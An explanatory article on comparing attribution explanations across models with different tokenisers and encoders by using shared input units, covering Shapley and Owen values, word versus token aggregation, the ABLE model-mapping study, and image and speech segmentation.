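# Comparing explanations across models with different architectures using shared input units

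## What is compared when two models are explained over the same input units

Comparing explanations across models is a way to find out whether two machine-learning models rely on the same parts of a shared input. The explanations compared here are attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They form a heatmap for a photograph and a list of weighted words for a text. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for attribution methods, divides these methods into two families. Gradient-based methods use derivatives of the output with respect to the input and need access to the model's weights. Perturbation-based methods modify the input and measure the effect on the output. Attributions computed from inputs and outputs alone are called black-box attributions, and anyone who can query a model can compute them. *Interpretation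 of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) classes such methods as model-agnostic because they use no information about a model's internal organisation.

Auditors can use these comparisons. Suppose a legal-advice service is choosing between two language models. It can download one, but the other runs on its developer's servers and is available only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text and sometimes probabilities. The auditor wants to know whether both models base their answers on the facts of a case. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shows how a model can fail this test, using two requests for legal advice. In one, the model's answer was most sensitive to the alleged crime. In the other, it was sensitive to the person's name, which should have had no bearing on the advice.

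Test accuracy may not reveal that a model relies on irrelevant words, and it can be higher for the worse model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained the predictions of two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier with the higher validation accuracy was much worse. One of the two, a support vector machine with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed *ABLE*, a method that maps language models by their attributions, from the related observation that two models can give the same answer to a question while relying on different parts of it.

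### Why native explanations do not line up

The newsgroup comparison is easy to read because both explanations are weighted words from the same post. A current language model receives token IDs instead of words. A tokeniser, a program that runs before the model, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) explain in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that most tokenisers work with subwords, a compromise between single characters (a small vocabulary but long sequences) and whole words (short sequences but a vocabulary that can never be complete). Byte-pair encoding, a common method, repeatedly merges neighbouring symbols that often occur together in a training corpus until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A frequent word usually becomes one token and a rare word several.

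Developers train their tokenisers on different corpora and choose different vocabulary sizes. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, 151,643 for Qwen 3, 199,998 for GPT-OSS and 262,144 for Gemma 3. Roberts and colleagues found that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is split into four to nine tokens, depending on the model. Over longer passages, the average number of characters per token still varied across ten tokenisers, by roughly 20–50% for most kinds of text and by 100% for emoji and strings of digits. Tokenisers can also differ between successive versions of one model. Anthropic updated the tokeniser when it replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, and the same input can now take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens.

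Models that accept pictures or sound have a comparable first stage, an encoder, which turns raw input of one modality (one kind of input, such as text, image or audio) into the vectors the rest of the model operates on. Many image encoders cut the picture into a grid of square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide and 256 if each is 14 pixels wide, and the two grids' lines coincide only at the picture's edges and midlines. Audio encoders commonly work on short frames. One second of speech makes 50 frames of 20 milliseconds or 25 frames of 40 milliseconds.

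Subwords, patches and frames are native tokens, the pieces into which a particular model splits its input. Two models may produce different numbers of attributions for the same input, such as four for a long word in one model and nine in the other, with no rule for pairing them. The attributions also differ in meaning, because a patch in one model's grid may contain a whole eye while the nearest patch in the other's contains half an eye and some of the cheek. Averaging over a word's tokens does not help much, because the mean attribution falls as the number of tokens rises, even if the total for the word stays the same.

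The common remedy is to define the units outside the models. A shared unit is a part of the input, such as a word, an image region or a stretch of speech, that stays the same for every model in the comparison. The idea goes back to Ribeiro and colleagues, who separated the features a classifier uses from the representation people read in its explanation. Their explanations represented a text by which words were present and an image by which superpixels (contiguous areas of similar pixels) were present, regardless of the features the classifier used. Wang and colleagues instead mostly compute gradient-based scores on each model's native tokens and then convert them to word scores. This requires the model's weights, which the auditor does not have for the model behind the API.

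### From coalitions to attributions

When models share input units, the black-box procedure is the same for each. Let $x$ be the input, $m$ a model, and $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ the index set of the units.

1. Choose the units $u_1, \dots, u_n$.
2. Choose coalitions. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the units that stays in the input while the rest go. There are $2^n$ of them, counting the empty coalition and the complete one.
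3. For each coalition, build an input $x_S$ that keeps the units in $S$ and takes out the others with a removal operator, a fixed rule such as deleting a word, blurring a region or inserting silence.
4. Run model $m$ on $x_S$.
5. Read an output score $v_m(S)$, a single number such as the log-probability of a particular answer.
6. Turn the scores into one number per unit.

Each model still applies its own tokeniser or encoder to $x_S$. The auditor doesn't need to know how each model splits the input, since the comparison uses only the edited inputs and the scores. However, the units limit what the comparison can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain that label, because it depends on the tint of the whole picture.

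In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) runs a pipeline of this form on decision models, which return probabilities over a declared list of options and generate no text. In the paper's running example, a model reads a note on a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pressure, very low blood pressure and a worried family, and must choose between three levels of urgency. It gives "immediate" a probability of 0.896. The pipeline removes many different combinations of words from the note and records the probability of "immediate" for each set of remaining words, called a coalition. Evaluating 512 coalitions takes between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds per input. Delaunay could also use subwords as units because all five open-weight models in the audit derive from the same Qwen3.5 backbone, but this option isn't available to an auditor comparing models from different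 families.

Reading the score takes more care if a model returns only sampled text, because two answers to the same prompt will differ by chance. Rauba and colleagues therefore draw many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one, and compare the two sets. (They swap a token for a close neighbour in meaning instead of removing it, but the difficulty is the same.)

Researchers have several ways to turn the scores into attributions. The cheapest is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output score when one unit disappears from the complete input:

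$$\ell_i(m) = v_m(N) - v_m(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes $n + 1$ runs of the model. As Delaunay notes, it handles redundant units poorly. If two clinical signs in a note each suffice for a verdict of "immediate", removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both receive a score of zero.

The Shapley value avoids this by looking at smaller coalitions as well. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define it through the orders in which the members can join. Start with no units, add them one at a time in some order $\pi$, and note how much the score changes at the moment when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of the unit is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

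$$\phi_i(m) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v_m(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v_m(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$. If either of the two clinical signs alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and both together also give 1, the sign that comes first in $\pi$ gets the credit, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Four properties single out the Shapley value from every other way of dividing the total. A unit that never changes the score in any coalition receives zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every coalition receive the same amount. The values add up to the score of the complete input; in game theory the empty coalition is worth zero by definition, whereas a model usually returns some score for an empty input, so in practice the sum is $v_m(N) - v_m(\varnothing)$. The last property is linearity: the values for a sum of two scores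 are the sums of the values for each. Linearity matters a good deal for comparing models, because it implies that

$$\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B) = \phi_i(v_A - v_B).$$

Subtracting one model's Shapley values from another's gives the Shapley values of the difference between their scores. This makes sense only if the two scores are on the same scale.

An exact calculation takes $2^n$ runs, which is about a thousand for ten units and about a million for twenty. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling orders at random or by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the regression approach, and its SHAP framework brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining single predictions.

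Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a third method, LIME. It samples coalitions and fits a linear function that predicts the score based on which units are present, giving more weight to coalitions close to the complete input. The function's coefficients are the attributions.

### A worked example: "not good"

Take two models that judge whether a review is positive, and give them the phrase "not good". The units are the two words, the removal operator deletes a word, and the output score is the log-odds of a positive review, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. A score of 0 means an even chance, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. Suppose the four coalitions produce these scores:

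| Words left in the input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not good" | −2 | 2 |

The two words can be added in only two orders. In model A, adding "not" first moves the score from 0 to −1, a change of −1, and adding it second moves the score from 2 to −2, a change of −4. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −2.5. "Good" contributes 2 when added first and −1 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The two values sum to −2, the score of the whole phrase. In model B, "not" changes nothing in either order and "good" adds 2 in both, so their Shapley values are 0 and 2.

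The comparison shows that, for this phrase and this way of removing words, "not" affects model A's output but not model B's. Model A scores the phrase 4 points below model B, and by linearity "not" accounts for 2.5 points of that gap and "good" for 1.5. The four scores don't show whether "not" would also have no effect on model B's output in "not a good film" or in other kinds of sentence.

The values for "good", 0.5 for model A and 2 for model B, do not show that model A depends on the word a quarter as much. "Good" changes model A's score by 2 when it appears alone and by −1 when it appears alongside "not", and the average is small because these effects partly cancel. The leave-one-out scores for model A are −4 for "not" and −1 for "good", so the two methods give "good" opposite signs. (A linear surrogate with equal weights on all four coalitions reproduces the Shapley values here, and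 one that gives the empty input no weight reproduces the leave-one-out scores.) The methods differ because the words interact, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Separately, "not" changes the score by −1 and "good" changes it by 2, which would sum to 1, but together they change it by −2. Model B has no interaction, so its leave-one-out scores equal its Shapley values.

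Equal attributions do not guarantee equal behaviour. A hypothetical model C with scores of 0, −2.5, 0.5 and −2 for the same four coalitions has the same Shapley values as model A. But model C classifies "good" on its own as barely positive, at about 62%, compared with 88% for model A.

### Four claims

A researcher who holds attributions from two models over the same units may want to claim any of the following:

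- The models' outputs depend on different units.
- One model depends more on a particular unit than the other does.
- The difference in architecture causes the difference in attributions.
- The models compute their outputs differently inside.

The claim that two models' outputs depend on different units is about which units affect each output at all, as with "not" in the example. Claiming that one model depends more on a unit than the other requires a common scale for the scores and a decision about what "more" means when a unit's effects change sign, as those of "good" do in model A.

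Blaming the architecture goes further, since it is a claim about what caused the models to differ. It means that model B would have responded to "not" if its developers had changed only the architecture. But models A and B probably also had different training data and different tokenisers. The claim about internal computation concerns the steps between input and output, which a black-box attribution does not measure. How far attributions can support that claim is a separate problem of inference.

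In practice, it is easy to confuse how a model computes its output with how that output depends on the input. Wang and colleagues computed their main results for 239 language models with gradients. They write that a representation of a model should capture "how a model arrives at its output", and then explain this as how the model depends on the evidence in its input. When they arranged a selection of the models in a tree by similarity of attributions, the Yi models fell close to the Llama family, which they connect with the Yi models' Llama-like architecture. Qwen2 and Qwen3 fell far apart, which they connect with reported changes in training. They are more cautious in their limitations, where they write that similar training data, objectives, architectures or fine-tuning tasks may each lead to similar patterns of dependence on the input.

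## Words as shared units for models with different tokenisers

The word is the usual shared unit for text. *Interpreto* reports attributions for whole words by default, because subwords are hard to interpret, but users can switch to tokens or sentences. According to its paper, four other attribution libraries (Captum, Ferret, Inseq and SHAP) offer no such choice.

A researcher can compute a word's attribution in two ways. The first is to compute an attribution for every native token and add up the scores of the tokens in the word. The second is to use words as the units from the start, so that the removal operator removes each word whole or not at all. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls the first method "indirect" and the second "direct". It justifies the indirect method partly on the grounds that Shapley values for tokens sum to the model's score, so the word totals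 do too. But many different sets of word totals sum to the same score, and the two methods can produce different sets.

### A word that only one tokeniser splits

Suppose an input consists of two words, *a* and *b*. Model P's tokeniser splits *b* into two subwords, and model Q's tokeniser keeps it whole. Each model returns 1 if both complete words are present and 0 otherwise, so the two models give the same score whichever whole words are removed.

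Model P receives three tokens, and its score rises from 0 to 1 when the last of them arrives. Each token comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The values of the two subwords in *b* add up to 2/3, while *a* has 1/3. Model Q receives two tokens, and each comes last in half of the orders.

| Model and method | Word *a* | Word *b* |
|---|---|---|
| P, token scores added up | 1/3 | 2/3 |
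| P, whole words removed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q, token scores added up | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q, whole words removed | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If an auditor adds up token scores, the tokeniser alone would make model P appear to depend more on *b* than model Q does. The difference grows with the number of pieces, since a word in $k$ pieces receives $k/(k+1)$. In this example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" would receive 0.8 in a model that splits it into four tokens and 0.9 in one that splits it into nine. The other word would receive 0.2 and 0.1, so the first model would appear to depend on it twice as much.

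No simple correction for word length will fix this, because splitting a word can also lower its total. Suppose the words *a* and *b* name two clinical signs, either of which is enough for a verdict of "immediate", and model P needs both subwords of *b* to recognise the second sign. The score is then 1 if *a* or both subwords of *b* are present. In four of the six orders, *a* is added before *b* is complete and raises the score from 0 to 1, so *a* gets 2/3 and *b* gets 1/3. With whole words as units, each again gets 1/2.

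### The general rule

Harsanyi dividends show exactly when the two methods disagree. Set the score of the empty input to zero, by subtracting it from all the other scores if necessary. The dividend of a non-empty set of units $T$ is

$$d(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

The dividend of $T$ is the part of its score that no smaller set inside $T$ accounts for. For a single unit, this is the score of that unit alone, and for a pair, it is the score of the pair minus the scores of its two members. In the "not good" example, model A's dividends are −1 for "not" and 2 for "good". The phrase has a score of −2, so its dividend is −2 − (−1 + 2) = −3, which is the interaction between the words.

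The score of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, a form of the definition that appears in He, Shan and Zhou (2025), *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

For model A this gives "not" −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, as before.

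Now let the units be tokens, and let $G$ be the group of tokens that make up one word. If a researcher adds up the token scores, the word collects one share of $d(T)$ for each of its tokens in $T$:

$$\text{summed}(G) = \sum_{T} d(T)\, \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}$$

If whole words are the units, the dividend $d(T)$ can enter the score only once every word that $T$ touches is present. It therefore becomes part of the interaction among those words, and they share it equally. Writing $m_T$ for the number of words that $T$ touches,

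$$\text{whole}(G) = \sum_{T:\, T \cap G \neq \varnothing} \frac{d(T)}{m_T}.$$

(The comparison assumes that removing all of a word's tokens leaves the same input as removing the word, which depends on how the removal operator treats the text that remains.)

In model P, the only nonzero dividend is that of all three tokens, which equals 1. Word *b* has two of the three tokens, so its token scores sum to 2/3, but as a single unit it is one of two words and scores 1/2. In the example of the two clinical signs, $\{a\}$ has a dividend of 1, the two pieces of *b* together have a dividend of 1, and all three tokens have a dividend of −1. Word *b* therefore scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 when the researcher adds up its token scores, and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 when it is one unit.

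The two methods agree if no interaction crosses a word boundary, because each $T$ then touches only one word, which receives the whole dividend under both methods. They also agree if every interaction that crosses a boundary involves the same number of tokens from each word it touches. For example, both methods split the dividend of an interaction between one token of *a* and one token of *b* equally between the two words. Otherwise, they agree only if the discrepancies happen to cancel.

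Earlier work on tabular data found parts of this result. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the two methods agree if the model's prediction is a sum of separate functions, one per group of features, and the groups are statistically independent. They describe these conditions as sufficient but rarely met in practice. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) found in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* that, for Shapley scores based on a model's accuracy, interactions between two features cancel, so only interactions among three or more features make a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores.

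Jullum and colleagues ran simulations that partly fit this rule. With ten features in three or five groups, they found that the gap between the methods widened when features were more strongly correlated, but not when they added products of two features from different groups to a linear model. Their score for a coalition is the expected prediction given the features in it, so an absent feature can still affect the score through the features it correlates with. However, they also report a large gap for a model with non-linear interactions between pairs of features, even when all the features were independent. The dividend rule predicts no gap there, because a term that contains only two features cannot create a dividend for three or more. The random sampling they used to estimate the expected predictions may explain the gap.

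There is reason to expect uneven interactions in language models, because the pieces of a rare word often mean little separately. An effect that links such a word to "not" is likely to involve all of the word's pieces but only one token for "not".

Leave-one-out scores are sensitive to how a word is split into tokens, even when words do not interact. A unit's leave-one-out score is the sum of the dividends of every set that contains it, with each dividend counted in full. If a word's two subwords have an effect of 1 only when both are present, removing either one lowers the model's output by 1. The token scores then add up to 2, while the word's score is 1. If either subword is enough to produce the effect, removing only one changes nothing, so the token scores add up to 0, while the word's score is still 1.

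### Shapley values for groups of players

Game theorists had worked out how to treat groups of players long before researchers began explaining language models. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) uses the term *group Shapley value* for the Shapley value of a game whose players are groups of features. If each group contains the tokens of one word, this is the same as removing whole words. The usual Shapley properties all hold for the groups, and there are far fewer coalitions to evaluate. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, an exact calculation for 50 features needs $2^{50}$ coalitions, but only 32 if the features are put into five groups. They see no reason to add up single-feature values instead, since that takes longer and does not produce Shapley values for the groups.

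The auditor may still want to know which part of a word mattered. Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value gives each member of a group its own score without changing the group's total. It considers only orders in which the members of a group arrive one directly after another. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such values for explaining models, describes the other groups as joining "all or nothing" while the members of one's own group join one at a time. In terms of dividends, token $i$ in word $G$ receives

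$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{m_T\, |T \cap G|}.$$

The words that $T$ touches first share the dividend equally, and each word then divides its share among its tokens in $T$.

For model P, this leaves out the two orders in which *a* arrives between the two halves of *b*. In the remaining four, *a* comes last twice and each half of *b* comes last once, so the Owen values are 1/2 for *a* and 1/4 for each subword. The total for *b* is therefore 1/2, the same as in model Q. This match follows from a 1992 result by Winter, cited by He and colleagues, that the Owen values in a group always add up to the group's Shapley value in the game played by groups. According to *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), scores from a related method, the Banzhaf–Owen value, do not always add up to the total, which makes it less convenient here.

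An auditor can therefore report word scores that are comparable between models P and Q, and add subword scores as detail about model P only.

### ABLE: adding up token scores for 239 models

The largest comparison of this kind adds up token scores. Wang and colleagues used ABLE (Attribution-Based Large-model Embedding) to map 239 open-weight models from 24 families, with between 0.07 and 72 billion parameters each. ABLE condenses each model's attributions into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, so that models with similar attributions have similar lists.

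Every model received the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA and CommonsenseQA. For each answer option, the output score is the log-probability of the option's text given the question, regardless of which option is correct. The main attribution method, Gradient × Input, multiplies the embedding of a question token (here, the vector that represents the token inside the model) entry by entry with the gradient of the output score with respect to that vector, then adds up the products. One forward and one backward pass give the attribution scores of all the question tokens for one option. The calculation for all 239 models took 18.5 hours on eight graphics cards.

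To align the models, Wang and colleagues divide each token's score evenly among its characters. They then add up the character scores between one space and the next to get a word score, and assign the score of a space to the word before it. A token that lies wholly inside a word contributes its entire score to that word, so for most tokens the procedure is plain addition. The division matters when a token covers a space or parts of two words. Many tokenisers attach a space to the front of the next word. If the tokeniser counts that space as part of the token, a token made of a space and "good" has five characters, and a fifth of its score goes to the previous word.

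Each model then has a list of around 100,000 scores, one for each combination of word and answer option. Multiplying this list by a matrix of random numbers (a random projection) shortens it to 256 numbers and approximately preserves the distances between models.

Gradient × Input scores need not sum to the model's output score, so the fractions for models P and Q do not apply here, but a similar effect can arise. Suppose a model's score is the product of one number per token, and all these numbers equal 1. Each token then has a Gradient × Input score of 1. If *b* has two tokens, the word scores are 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*. If *b* has one token, both word scores are 1. Several of the analyses use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The cosine similarity between these two lists of word scores is 0.95, even though removing a whole word has the same effect on both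 models.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the embeddings can be used to identify related models, such as a model and its fine-tuned version. They collected 45 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 90 without one, trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared ABLE with five baselines. The Random baseline guesses whether a pair is related, and Greedy labels every pair from the same organisation as related. PhyloLM represents a model by how similar its output is to that of other models, and Log-Likelihood represents it by the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of texts. UTS (Unified Topological Signatures), which they had to adapt to these models, describes the geometry of the vectors a model produces for a set of documents.

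| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.489 | 0.367 | 0.733 | 0.489 | 0.550 |
| Greedy | 0.674 | 0.527 | 0.222 | 0.309 | 0.561 |
| PhyloLM | 0.704 | 0.596 | 0.844 | 0.667 | 0.893 |
| Log-Likelihood | 0.721 | 0.586 | 0.861 | 0.692 | 0.891 |
| UTS | 0.815 | 0.662 | **0.956** | 0.778 | **0.911** |
| ABLE | **0.867** | **0.836** | 0.756 | **0.790** | 0.906 |

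Precision is the share of predicted relationships that were documented, and recall is the share of documented relationships that the classifier found. F1 combines the two, and AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a related pair above an unrelated one. ABLE has the best accuracy, precision and F1. UTS has the best recall and AUC, and PhyloLM and Log-Likelihood also have higher recall than ABLE.

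Each test set has only 27 pairs, so one pair changes the accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and ABLE's lead of 5.2 points over UTS amounts to between one and two pairs. The differences between them in F1 and AUC are smaller than the variation across seeds. A rule that called every pair unrelated would be right about two-thirds of the time. Some of the "unrelated" pairs may be related, since the label means only that Wang and colleagues found no documentation of a relationship.

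They separately tested ABLE against MoTHer, which compares the weights themselves and so works only for models whose weight matrices have the same shapes. On 150 pairs from 88 such models, ABLE had higher accuracy (0.913 against 0.880), precision and F1, while MoTHer had higher recall (0.960 against 0.840) and AUC (0.974 against 0.942).

Tokenisers complicate these results. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokeniser, so any trace of the tokeniser in the word scores will make related models look more alike. That would help ABLE detect relationships, but it would not be evidence that the models depend on the same words. Another of their experiments, which largely avoids this problem, mixed the weights of three variants of Llama-2-7B (the base model, the chat model and Vicuna) in different proportions. Vicuna's weights are much closer to the base model's than the chat model's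 are, and ABLE placed Vicuna close to the base model and the chat model much farther away. The embeddings therefore reflect more than the tokeniser, but it remains unclear how much of the distance between two model families comes from the tokeniser.

Wang and colleagues recommend using similar embeddings to select pairs of models for further investigation. They warn against treating the similarity as direct proof that one model derives from another, or using it to decide questions of provenance or infringement. They followed this approach with seven models whose origins were undocumented, inconsistent or in dispute. In each case, ABLE's closest match had weights of a compatible shape, and in six cases the weights were close enough to suggest a derivative. For Dolly-v2-12b, for example, ABLE's closest match was Pythia-12b, while the two methods based on outputs returned smaller Pythia models.

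The embeddings also predict benchmark scores. A linear regression was trained on all the models but one and used to predict the held-out model's score. The rank correlation between predicted and reported scores was between 0.82 and 0.89 on five benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks had supplied questions for the embeddings, but removing those questions changed the correlations by at most 0.024, so the overlap does not explain the result. However, the training set could still include close relatives of the held-out model, so the predictions may partly depend on similarities within a model family. Testing whether attributions carry information about ability would require holding out whole families.

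In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated a case study on eight models of the Llama-2 family, using black-box attribution instead of gradients. They deleted words from 500 questions and measured the change in the log-probability of each option. As with gradients, the results separated related models from independent ones. Five separate sets of 100 questions gave almost the same pattern, with a mean correlation of 0.988. Deleting whole words avoids the problem of adding up subwords. But the test covered only one model family, so it does not show how well the method works across families, and Wang and colleagues leave API-only models to future work.

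### Words, phrases or sentences

Removing whole words gives every model the same units, but the importance of 1/2 for *b* still depends on the choice of words as units. If *a* and *b* form a phrase, and a third word *c* is also necessary for the output, each of the three words has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the phrase is treated as one unit, the phrase and *c* get 1/2 each, so the importance of *c* rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the model has not changed. Every attribution depends on how the input is divided, so attributions for two models are comparable only if the division is the same for both.

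Phrases make sense as units when single words do not carry the meaning. Removing "New" from "New York" leaves the name of another city, so a model's output for "York" is weak evidence of how it used the original name. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to single words in *CafGa*, along with the burden of handling each word of a long text separately. Their interactive tool, also called CafGa, lets users choose the segments and then shows how the output changes as segments are added or removed. In a user study, participants found its explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. When comparing models, though, someone who adjusts the segments until one model's explanation looks sensible has fitted the units to that model, so the segments should be final before the first model runs.

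The evidence for still larger units comes mainly from Zafar and colleagues, who compared sentences with tokens. Approximate Shapley values varied less between repeated calculations when the units were sentences, as expected, because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens and the same number of model runs covers a larger share of the possible coalitions. Sentence scores were also better at distinguishing a trained classifier from a copy that kept its encoder (the layers that turn the text into vectors) but had random weights in all other layers. On film reviews, the two classifiers' highest-scoring quarters of sentences had no overlap in almost half of the cases. Two trained copies of the same classifier agreed more on sentences than on tokens. Human annotators who saw highlighted sentences labelled texts more accurately than those who saw highlighted tokens, and took about as long or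 less.

Sentence-level explanations are easier to read and more stable, but larger units hide disagreements. Suppose two models rate a review as positive because of the same sentence, but one relies on the word "brilliant" and the other on the director's name. Their scores for the sentence can be identical. In the "not good" example, treating the phrase as one unit gives a score of −2 for model A and 2 for model B. The auditor learns that the models disagree about the phrase, but not that "not" has no effect on model B's output there.

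With the Owen value, the auditor doesn't have to make this choice. If words are the players and sentences are the groups, each word gets a score, and the scores in a sentence add up to that sentence's Shapley value. The auditor can compare the models sentence by sentence and look at the words only where the sentence scores are large or differ between models. The word scores generally differ from those calculated without grouping, so the auditor has to use the same grouping for all models.

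Smaller units do not remove every ambiguity either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) discusses the syllogism "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal". A high attribution for "Socrates" could reflect the name itself, its role as the subject of a premise, its place in a pattern of reasoning, or just its capital letter. The paper makes this point about tokens, but it also applies to words. Two models may assign "Socrates" the same score for different reasons, and changing the size of the unit will not reveal this. The auditor would have to change the input in other ways, such as replacing the name or writing it in lower case.

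### Languages without spaces, and code

Splitting a text at its spaces works tolerably for English, although punctuation stays attached to words, so "good" and "good." count as different units. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words. The Chinese sentence 我喜欢这部电影 ("I like this film") would be a single unit, and every attribution method would assign it the entire score. Wang and colleagues evaluated their alignment on English multiple-choice questions and acknowledge that it may not suit such languages or code. They suggest aligning scores by byte or using a segmentation that takes account of word structure. Aligning by byte would still involve adding up token scores, so it wouldn't remove the effect of splitting a word into tokens.

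Researchers can instead run a word segmenter, a program that marks word boundaries, and use the same words for every model. Chinese segmenters sometimes disagree, and one may divide the example into four words while another separates 这 ("this") from the measure word 部 and gets five. If a model's output needed every word, each word would score 1/4 in the first case and 1/5 in the second. Either segmentation works for comparing two models if it is used for both. The segmentation should not come from one model's tokeniser, because the units would then match that model's tokens but not the other's.

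Comparisons across languages are harder. A German compound such as "Krankenversicherungsbeitrag" is one word where English has three ("health insurance contribution"). If a model concentrates its attributions on fewer words in German than in English, the difference may be due more to German spelling than to the model.

Many spaces in code are optional. Splitting at spaces turns `if(x<limit)return x;` into two units and `if (x < limit) return x;` into six, although the two lines are the same program. The programming language's grammar provides better units. A lexer, the part of a compiler that recognises names, numbers and symbols, finds the same nine elements in both lines. For longer programs, whole statements or functions can serve as units, as sentences can in prose.

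## Image regions and speech segments as shared units for models with different encoders

Photographs have no spaces or grammar, and speakers rarely pause after every word, so researchers have to choose how to divide images and speech into shared units. For images, they usually choose grid cells, superpixels or object masks. For audio, they choose fixed-length windows, phonemes (the single sounds that make up words) or segments that each contain one word.

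### Grid cells, superpixels and text boxes

Dividing images into a grid avoids the errors a segmentation program can make. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used a grid of 7 × 7 cells to compare thirteen image classifiers. Some were convolutional networks (CNNs), which combine neighbouring pixels first, and some were transformers, in which any part of an image can affect how the model represents any other part. For 5,000 images, Jiang and colleagues searched for sets of cells that preserved at least 90% of the model's original confidence when all other cells were blurred, and that contained no smaller set that also did so. These sets averaged 8.0 cells for Swin-T, a transformer, and 6.0 for ResNet50-D, a CNN.

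The position of the grid lines can still matter. Grid lines cut through objects, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which presents a segmentation method that follows objects, reports coarse and misaligned heatmaps for grids. The lines may also fit one encoder's patches better than another's. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 49 cells is 32 pixels wide, which is exactly two patches in a model with 16-pixel patches. In a model with 14-pixel patches, every inner grid line runs through a row or column of patches, so removing a cell leaves some patches partly covered. An auditor can check whether the grid's position matters by shifting it a few pixels and repeating the comparison.

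Superpixels follow the picture's content more closely, on the assumption that pixels of similar colour belong together. SLIC, a common algorithm, clusters pixels by colour and position. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw superpixels by hand, points out that two different objects can end up in one superpixel, and *O-Shap* adds that one object can be split across several. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly between four superpixel algorithms. Regions from Quickshift, which LIME used by default, corresponded least to those a person had marked as relevant.

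Segmentation can affect an explanation more than the attribution method does. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) scored combinations of segmentation and attribution methods by how well the attributions reflected each region's actual effect on the model. Switching from a grid to SLIC raised LIME's score from 15.0% to 17.4% and SHAP's from 14.6% to 17.5%. With the same segmentation, four of the five attribution methods differed by at most 1.4 points. The exception was CIU, which scored about three points lower than the next method on a grid.

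On scanned documents, superpixels can hide what a model relies on. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned pages in 16 categories. Many of its pages carry an identification code that gives away the category, and earlier studies had found that classifiers exploit this. Telnoff and colleagues compared SLIC with units drawn around the text by optical character recognition (OCR), a program that locates and reads printed text. Among 60 pages, there were 15 on which the code was the most important OCR unit. SLIC put the code among its top five segments on only 5 of these, and on the other 10 its average rank was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. If one of two models relied on the codes and the other did not, SLIC could make their explanations look alike.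 (The 15 pages were chosen because the OCR units had found the code, so the count leaves out any pages where only SLIC found it.)

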